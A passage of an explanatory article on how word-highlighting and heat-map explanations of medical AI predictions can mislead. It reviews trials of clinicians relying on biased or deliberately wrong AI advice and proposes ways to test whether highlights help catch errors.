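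But hints can't explain all the gains. On MedXpertQA, GPT-4o gained 24.8 points from the trainees' selection and 24.6 from the selection based on Qwen-72B, which answers only 16 percent of those questions correctly. Perhaps any shorter text would have helped, which could be tested with randomly chosen sentences. On the JAMA cases, the choice of sentences clearly mattered. GPT-4o gained 10.2 points from the trainees' selection, 4.0 from Qwen-72B's and 0.7 from Llama-70B's. Llama-70B agreed with the trainees more often than Qwen-72B did, so closer agreement with physicians did not make a selection more useful.

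Some correct answers became wrong after the deletions. Hao and colleagues call their share the spurious rate:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\text{number right on the full case but wrong on the shortened one}}{\text{number right on the full case}}$$

The rate of spurious errors ranged from 1.6 percent for Llama-70B on MMLU to 18.5 percent for Qwen-14B on Medbullets. The researchers interpret a high rate as reliance on irrelevant information. But they told trainees to give low relevance to findings that only help rule out other diagnoses. If a model wrongly chose pneumonia partly because the case excluded heart failure, trainees following these instructions would give that legitimate evidence low relevance, and the error would count as spurious.

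### Words left out of the heart-failure map

Researchers often clean up a map of highlighted words before showing it to a clinician. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients with heart failure would die in hospital, using admission notes and measurements from 9,989 patients. Its ROC-AUC was 0.84 on other patients from the same hospital and 0.77 on patients from other US hospitals.

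To explain the predictions, they computed integrated-gradients scores for every token in the test patients' notes. They dropped numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters for readability. They also removed common words such as "in", "to" and "with", which scored high but were unlikely to help distinguish patients by prognosis. A clinician then interpreted the top 20 remaining terms.

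High scores for "in" and "to" may mean that integrated gradients gives misleading scores on these notes, or that the model reacts to how a note is written. A reader who sees only the 20 medical terms will not know to consider either possibility.

The filter for short tokens can also change what a term seems to mean, because it removes "no" and "mg". If a note reads "no pain", this leaves only "pain", which was one of the two leading terms. The map may correctly show that the word matters, but readers can't tell whether the patients had pain.

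The clinician's interpretations show how easily people find a reason for a highlighted word. Gao and colleagues link "status", "reflex" and "shock" to patients' mental well-being. But in intensive care, "shock" usually means a dangerous failure of the circulation, and "status" is often part of "status post", which means "after", as in "status post surgery". Checking the sentences in which each term scored highly would show which meaning applies.

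### Colors, thresholds and hidden text

The color scale can reverse the apparent meaning of a score. Suppose the scores for "Pneumonia" over "Bronchitis" run from −0.5 to 2.0, and a program stretches a blue-white-red scale over that range. White then stands for 0.75, so a word with a score of 0.5, which favors pneumonia, looks pale blue, as if it favored bronchitis. Fixing white at zero prevents this.

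Thresholds hide words that score just below them. If the four highest scores are 0.90, 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30, a display of the top three words omits one that scored almost the same as the third. A display of only positive scores could omit the strongest evidence in the prompt, such as "clear lungs" with a score of −0.8.

Hidden template text can distort a map even more. In this invented example, the scores are absolute values, and the program shows the clinician only the patient's description.

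| Part of the prompt | Score | Share of everything | Share of the visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat markers and system instructions | 1.50 | 50% | hidden |
| "Answer with one word" | 1.00 | 33% | hidden |
| crackles | 0.30 | 10% | 60% |
| fever | 0.15 | 5% | 30% |
| cough | 0.05 | 2% | 10% |

The clinician sees a map dominated by "crackles", although five sixths of the total attribution lies outside the description. A grey box labelled "instructions, 83 percent" would correct this impression, and could also report the share that fell on punctuation and common words.

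People's opinions of an explanation also depend on its format. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), members of the public and medical students looked at explanations of a cancer-risk prediction. They said they understood and trusted one method's explanations more than SHAP's, but this seemed to be mainly because they preferred text to charts.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

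In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues used images to test whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

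According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), a British charity, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

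Later trials tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

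*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, which disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The advice diagnosed ALS instead and cited an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity that the physicians had never been given. A word map would have been little help because it scores only words in the prompt, but searching the case for "electromyogram" would have exposed the error in seconds.

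Qazi's trial compared good advice with bad but did not vary the explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues varied the explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or with no advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither of these gains was statistically significant.

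The benefit may come more from better advice than from a better explanation. GPT-4's first choice was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis and 65 percent when it made a list. The advantage persisted in a statistical model that adjusted for these differences, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

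When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the advice 80 percent of the time with the list, 30.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the bare diagnosis. The wrong cases were not identical across formats, but these figures are no evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists reject bad advice more often than a bare diagnosis did.

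Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, included heat maps, the closest counterpart to highlighted words. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw the AI's advice.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
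|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Whether the AI was right or wrong, the heat map made little difference, but the written explanation made people follow the AI more. Similarly, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding a SmoothGrad map brought it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

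In a harder task, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice from the AI hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, but their first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers credit the physicians' expertise, which may be part of the explanation, since medical students relied on the AI more in the same task. Heat maps and written explanations made the physicians significantly more confident, although neither improved their accuracy more than the plain prediction did.

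A warning about reliability may work better than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher on reasoning (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped.

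### What physicians and patients prefer

In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

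A word map provides neither kind of explanation, but a substitution test gives the counterfactual directly, such as "With clear lungs, the model would have answered bronchitis." The written explanations in the dermatology study showed that satisfaction with an explanation is not evidence that it improves decisions.

### A quick check or false reassurance

One argument for highlighting is its speed. A physician with two minutes to read a long discharge summary can't test every sentence, but with highlighting may notice at once that a pneumonia answer is based on "pneumonia ruled out". Hao and colleagues found that models sometimes relied on an extreme laboratory value unrelated to the question, and highlighting could reveal that too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit for decisions, but the trial included only correct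 advice, so it can't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the opposing case in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argued that a heat map shows which part of the input a model used, but not whether the model used it sensibly, and that people tend to assume it did. They recommended thorough validation of the model's performance over explanations of single decisions. Jabbour's result supports their argument, since clinicians followed the biased model even when the heat map highlighted an irrelevant feature.

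Whether highlights help may depend on what they replace. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. The highlights look odd for 8 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, and a physician who checks a wrong answer catches the error 70 percent of the time.

| What the physician checks | Answers checked | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 | 14 |
| Answers with an odd-looking map | 16 | 5.6 |
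| Answers picked at random | 16 | 2.2 |

If a physician has time for only 16 checks, using the map more than doubles the number of errors caught. If the physician would otherwise have checked everything, trusting the normal-looking maps lets through more than eight additional errors. An odd map is therefore a good reason to look again, but a sensible-looking map doesn't justify skipping a check. The invented figures also assume that the physician notices an odd map, and the clinicians in Jabbour's trial often failed to act on such maps.

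Before introducing highlights, a hospital can test whether they help its own physicians catch the model's errors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable control. In ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but, without telling the physicians, shuffled the explanation so that each contribution was assigned to the wrong feature. The hospital would instead shuffle the scores among the words and include some wrong answers. If physicians catch as many errors with the shuffled highlights as with the real ones, the highlights aren't helping them find mistakes.
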